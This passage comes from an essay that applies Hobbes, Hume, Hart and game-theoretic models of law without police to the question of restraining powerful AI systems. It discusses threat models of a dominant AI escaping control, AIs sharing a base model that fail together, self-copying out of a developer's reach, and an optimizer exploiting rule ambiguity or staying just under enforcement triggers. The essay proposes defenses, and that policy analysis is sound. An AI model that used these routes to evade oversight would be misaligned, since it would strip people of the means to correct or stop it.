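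Hobbes also answered a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever that pays. Hobbes replied that breaking covenants is against the Foole's own interest. A man can't defend himself alone, and allies who learn that he breaks his word will keep him only by mistake, which he can't count on beforehand. This argument works against a human Foole, who needs allies and can't foresee other people's errors, but a superhuman optimizer might be able to defend itself without allies and might predict errors very well.

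Hobbes recognised this limit to his argument. He wrote that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule at his own discretion.

David Hume drew a similar conclusion about justice in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined creatures living among us who could reason but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could own nothing against our will. The sceptics' farmer has the same relation to the hen.

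Hume thought animals were too weak for justice to restrain how humans treat them, and said that Europeans' superiority over Indigenous Americans had tempted Europeans to imagine that they could throw off justice there too. He also thought that men, when united, had enough force to keep women in slavery everywhere, but that women commonly managed to break up the men's "confederacy" and share in the rights of society. So on Hume's account, a weaker group can have rights if the stronger group doesn't act together.

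The 19th-century legal philosopher John Austin made superiority part of the definition of law. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) explains that Austin took laws to be commands from a sovereign, whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. On this view, no law can bind the sovereign. Austin classed constitutional and international law as a kind of morality, which rulers follow partly for fear of provoking general hostility. An AI that everyone obeyed and nobody could punish would be a sovereign in this sense, so its subjects would have no law to use against it.

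H. L. A. Hart rejected most of Austin's theory. Legislators usually pass laws that apply to themselves, and a constitution can limit every institution, so many legal systems have no unlimited sovereign. But in *The Concept of Law* Hart kept a weaker version of Hobbes's premise, which he called "approximate equality". No individual is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. Everyone therefore benefits from mutual restraint, and the majority who obey willingly can together coerce the few who don't.

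Hart also thought that if some people were immensely stronger than others and needed less rest, they might have much to gain from aggression and little from restraint. He already saw this problem in relations between states, which were so unequal that sanctions against a strong one could be useless or dangerous, and for a long time international law had stayed away from vital issues. An AI needs no sleep and can run in thousands of places at once.

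Hobbes and Austin held that law needs someone stronger than each of its subjects. Hart held only that no subject may be stronger than all the others together. The examples of merchants, kings and states are good evidence against the first claim but very little evidence against Hart's.

### Two buyers and a dishonest seller

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, modeled how law could function without police. Their model assumes neither a government that can punish nor people who are naturally inclined to obey. Most accounts of the rule of law assume one or the other, as they point out elsewhere.

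One seller deals with two buyers in every period. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them by delivering something worthless. The only thing a buyer can do about it is refuse to buy for one period. Suppose the goods sell for $100 and cost the seller $60, and the seller values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. Cheating saves $60. If only the victim stays away, the seller loses 0.9 × $40 = $36, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses $72, and it doesn't. With *n* buyers boycotting, a price *P*, a cost *c* and a discount factor *d*, cheating doesn't pay when

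*c* < *nd*(*P* − *c*).

The second buyer must therefore give up a favourable purchase to punish a wrong done to someone else. It has a selfish reason to do so, because the others will use its choice to predict what it will do later. If it keeps buying, the first buyer concludes that the arrangement no longer suits the second and stops boycotting too, which leaves the seller free to cheat them both.

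The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Each has its own view, which the other can't inspect. One may care about late delivery and the other about packaging. So they rely on a third party that commands no force, such as a merchants' court or village elders, to classify deliveries as wrongful or not.

A buyer joins the boycott only if that classification fits its own view well enough. Let *r* be the share of the wrongs this buyer minds that the classification also condemns. If *V* is the value of a good delivery and *w* is the chance in each period that the seller could cheat, the second buyer joins when

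*r* ≥ [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × [(1 − *w*)*V* − *P*] / *wV*.

The last fraction is the buyer's loss from sitting out one period divided by its average loss per period from cheating. If a good delivery is worth $150 and the seller could cheat in one period out of ten, these amounts are $35 and $15, and *r* must be at least 0.26. The buyer who starts the boycott has to sit out two periods without knowing whether the other buyer will join. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will, *r* must be at least 0.68.

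On this account, a court can be useful even if it can't make anyone obey, because it tells everybody else when to act together. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law tends to be public, stable, general and impartial. For example, a classification that protected only one buyer's interests would not attract the other buyer's support.

Vague rules do more harm when enforcement depends on a boycott than they do between neighbours with a hedge. If the two buyers often disagreed about which acts were wrongful, and one stayed out of a boycott, the other couldn't tell whether that buyer had read the rule differently or the arrangement was breaking down. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that coordination can survive only a limited amount of such disagreement. An optimizer would have a reason to look for acts that its potential punishers would classify differently.

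In the model, a stable legal order can also exclude those whose help is not needed to punish wrongdoing. Suppose there is a third buyer, a peasant, and two members of the elite can deter the seller by themselves. A legal order that condemns only wrongs against the elite can then be stable. The peasant gets protection if the others might need the peasant's help, for instance if the seller will be able to deal with only two of the three buyers next period and nobody knows which two. By the same reasoning, a system of mutual punishment among AIs would protect people only if the AIs sometimes needed people's help to make a punishment work.

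Dependence weakens the arrangement too. Suppose a good delivery becomes worth $300 to each buyer while the price stays the same. Sitting out one period now costs $170, and the second buyer joins only if *r* is at least 0.63. Nobody would start a boycott, however good the classification, because the first buyer's threshold is above 1 even if the second is certain to join. People who relied on an AI for their medicine and wages would be in a similar position. Frequent dealings help because a boycott can then be short. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the first buyer's threshold drops to about 0.14.

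This is all theory, and it assumes that everybody can see what the seller delivered. But Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe as cases where people apparently kept legal order without a central enforcer.

### A king who needed money

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the interest, refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. The Crown didn't repay them until 1628. The lenders could do little because English kings could dismiss judges and claimed to be above the law.

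Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in 1689, and the new rulers behaved differently. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives two reasons. The Crown's opponents had dethroned two monarchs in about forty years, so they could credibly threaten to remove a third. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which let William fight a major war against France and gave him a reason to keep the bargain.

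The Bank of England, founded in 1694, gave the government more reason not to default. The government borrowed through the Bank, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government had stopped paying interest. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s. Interest rates also depend on how much people save and how well a state collects taxes, so they are only indirect evidence of lenders' trust. Still, lenders are unlikely to have lent the Crown so much if they had expected it to default as it had in 1617.

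Parliament could have abused its new power as the kings had. North and Weingast think it didn't partly because spending needed the agreement of several bodies and the courts were independent. Parliament also lacked the officials to interfere with property. An earlier Parliament had dismantled the royal machinery for doing so in 1641, and many groups would have resisted rebuilding it. A government that used AI to run its tax collection, records and police would already have such machinery, and so would an AI that took control of that government.

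The settlement protected people whose money or consent the Crown needed. In 1698 the same Parliament opened the slave trade to any English merchant who paid a duty, ending the Royal African Company's legal monopoly. The people these merchants bought had no rights against the Crown, although the merchants' own rights had become more secure.

### Law for states

Every constitution is hard to enforce because the government that is supposed to obey it also controls the police. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) argues that constitutional law is no better off in this respect than international law, which lawyers have long doubted because it lacks an enforcer. A supreme court has no army or treasury. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and hoped to make them effective by dividing power among officials whose ambition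 would lead them to check each other.

Popular American presidents nevertheless leave office after two terms, and populous states accept having no more senators than small ones. Goldsmith and Levinson draw their explanation from political science: law can restrain powerful actors only to the extent that it enables them even more. A president's party benefits from a system in which it can lose an election and win the next one, and breaking an important rule could bring that system down.

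They also warn that much compliance is only apparent. The US Supreme Court has rarely opposed a united national majority, and many countries that signed the treaty against landmines had no interest in using them. For the same reason, we would learn little from a long record of AIs obeying the law if the law had never required them to give up anything they wanted.

Some scholars of international relations think that states come to see their own interests differently when they help negotiate and apply treaties, so law changes more than the consequences of their actions. Developers can try to change what an AI wants much more directly, through training. But if training fails, restraint has to come from what other parties can do to the AI.

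### Punishment by exclusion

Those other parties need not use force. They can deny a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation, which Hathaway and Shapiro call "outcasting". The World Trade Organization, for example, has no police. When a country breaks its rules and won't comply with a ruling, the organization authorises the injured country to raise tariffs in return. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members may trade certain chemicals only with other members, and a member that breaks the protocol's limits can lose its trading rights.

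Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion has weaknesses. It can't work on a party with little left to lose, such as Burma under its military government, which was already very isolated, or when nobody can trace the violation to its source. It also favours the powerful. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling and received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States had at one point supplied 58 percent of Antigua's imports, and four years later Antigua still hadn't used that permission, probably in part because it had far more to lose from a rupture.

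Whether exclusion requires force depends on what the others are withholding. Countries can stop trading with an offender whether or not it agrees. But if a port forbids an unsafe tanker to sail and the crew sails anyway, someone has to stop the ship. Similarly, a cloud company can refuse to sell an AI more computing time, but making it give up machines it already controls is more like detaining the tanker.

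Law was effective against strong parties in these cases because no party was stronger than all the others together, the others could recognise a breach, and exclusion harmed the excluded party.

### One dominant AI

An AI stronger than everyone else combined fails the first condition by definition and would probably fail the third. If it had its own power stations and chip factories, a boycott would not hurt it. People might recognise every breach but be unable to do anything about it.

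So others would need to act before an AI became dominant. Suppose everyone else could together restrain an AI until it controlled half of the world's resources. An AI that started with a tenth, and whose resources doubled each year relative to everyone else's, would reach half in a little over three years. The courts took longer than that to decide whether the hunters in Wyoming could step across a corner.

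The growth might also be entirely lawful, in which case a coalition that waited for a breach would wait too long. Governments could instead treat a certain concentration of resources as a reason to intervene, much as competition authorities can block a merger before the merged company has overcharged anyone. That is prior control, and it would work only if an AI couldn't hide its resources behind separate companies and accounts.

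### Many comparable AIs

A world of many AIs with similar abilities meets Hart's condition much better. They could notice each other's breaches quickly, and each would lose a lot if the rest stopped dealing with it. Human courts could supply the shared classification, if enough AIs found that it suited their interests well enough.

The peasant's problem would remain. Suppose a wrongdoer gives in only when parties with 60 percent of world trade refuse to deal with it, and that AIs have 90 percent of trade and people have 10. If the AIs are united, they don't need people and have no reason to punish crimes against people. If AIs with more than 30 and up to 40 percent of world trade side with the wrongdoer, the other AIs can make it give in only with people's help. People would then have something to bargain with, much as Hume thought women did when men were divided. They would have this bargaining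 power more often if they controlled something the AIs couldn't easily replace, such as power stations or chip factories.

People could also appoint AIs to enforce human law directly. Kolt warns that an AI with influence over enforcement might be lenient about rules that hinder it. Very thorough enforcement would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the AIs could punish every act of dissent. An AI strong enough to restrain all the others would itself be the dominant AI that people were worried about.

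Madison's approach would divide the work so that no single AI could do all three of investigating a case, deciding it and carrying out the sentence. More AIs would then have to go wrong together for enforcement to fail. Whether they would depends largely on how alike they are.

### AIs that share a base model

If most legal agents run on a few base models, as Kolt expects, a population of AIs could look much more balanced than it is.

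A thousand agents of equal power could work for 1,000 different owners while 550 of them run on the same base model. If a flaw in that model leads all 550 to regard some new way of taking people's property as acceptable, the other 450 can't overpower them. The 550 would not have to plot or even communicate. Cutting them off from trade would also hurt them less than it would hurt a lone agent, because they could still trade among themselves.

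The flaw would also affect detection. Watchers built on the same model, like copies of one AI judge, would tend to miss the same breaches, so adding more of them would help little.

There is little direct evidence about AIs policing each other. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, shared checking stopped one organisation's cheating, but the study did not test whether a shared flaw could make all the checkers fail together.

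Using models from different developers would reduce this risk but not remove it, since developers often train on similar data with similar methods. It could also make agreement harder, because AIs with less in common may disagree more about what counts as a breach. A court can help with this, because the watchers could use different models to find suspicious acts and then all act on the court's public ruling.

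### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can still overpower the companies that build AI. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

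The government didn't have to win a trial first. All three conditions were present: Anthropic is far weaker than the United States, anyone with an account could have noticed if the models were still on sale, and the company depends on American customers, banks and data centres.

But the order was addressed to a company that could carry it out and had good reasons to do so, so it did not test whether the government could stop an AI that was resisting. Taking a model off the market is also a smaller step than destroying it, and this one was unavailable for only nineteen days. A similar order would be much harder to give if hospitals, tax offices and the army could not work without the model. The government would then be like the buyer who values the goods too much to start a boycott.

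The order also depended on Anthropic being able to switch off its models for everyone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall them. A developer also couldn't recall an AI that had copied itself to machines outside the developer's control.

### An AI that no longer needs its developer

Whether a government could restrain an AI that had left its developer's control depends partly on what the AI needs from others. As long as the AI has to buy chips and electricity, a government can order the suppliers to cut it off, much as one ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models.

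How much an AI would be harmed by losing its chip suppliers depends on how long its stocks would last and how long it would take to replace those suppliers. Suppose it has enough spare chips for three years and would need eight years to build its own factory. Being cut off would leave it with five years of growing shortage. If it could build the factory in two years, the cutoff might do it little harm. A government that wants to know whether it could still restrain such an AI should therefore compare these two times.

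One country's refusal would achieve little if another country took the AI in, and a government might be tempted to do that in return for the AI's services. Governments could partly address this with an agreement modeled on the Montreal Protocol, under which they would sell advanced chips only to countries that enforced certain rules, such as a ban on running powerful AIs without an operator who can shut them down. A country that sheltered such an AI would lose its chip supply. This would work only while the members controlled most of the world's chip production and valued the agreement more than what the AI offered them.

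To help keep this power, governments could also forbid any one AI or company to control everything it needs, from electricity to chip factories. They could ensure that hospitals and other essential services can run for some weeks without a given model, and test this regularly. They could also have people make the final decision to cut off supplies, and have those people consult models from several developers when judging whether a breach had occurred. The drawback is that governments would hold a great deal of power over anyone who uses AI, so limits like those Parliament placed on the Crown would matter here too.

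The countries would also need to agree on what would trigger a cut-off. Courts can leave the height of a landowner's airspace undefined because a dispute about it harms two parties at most. A coalition that disagreed about whether an AI had gone too far might not act at all. A clear trigger would avoid that, but an optimizer could stay just short of it. Governments would therefore have to set the trigger well below the point where they could no longer respond.
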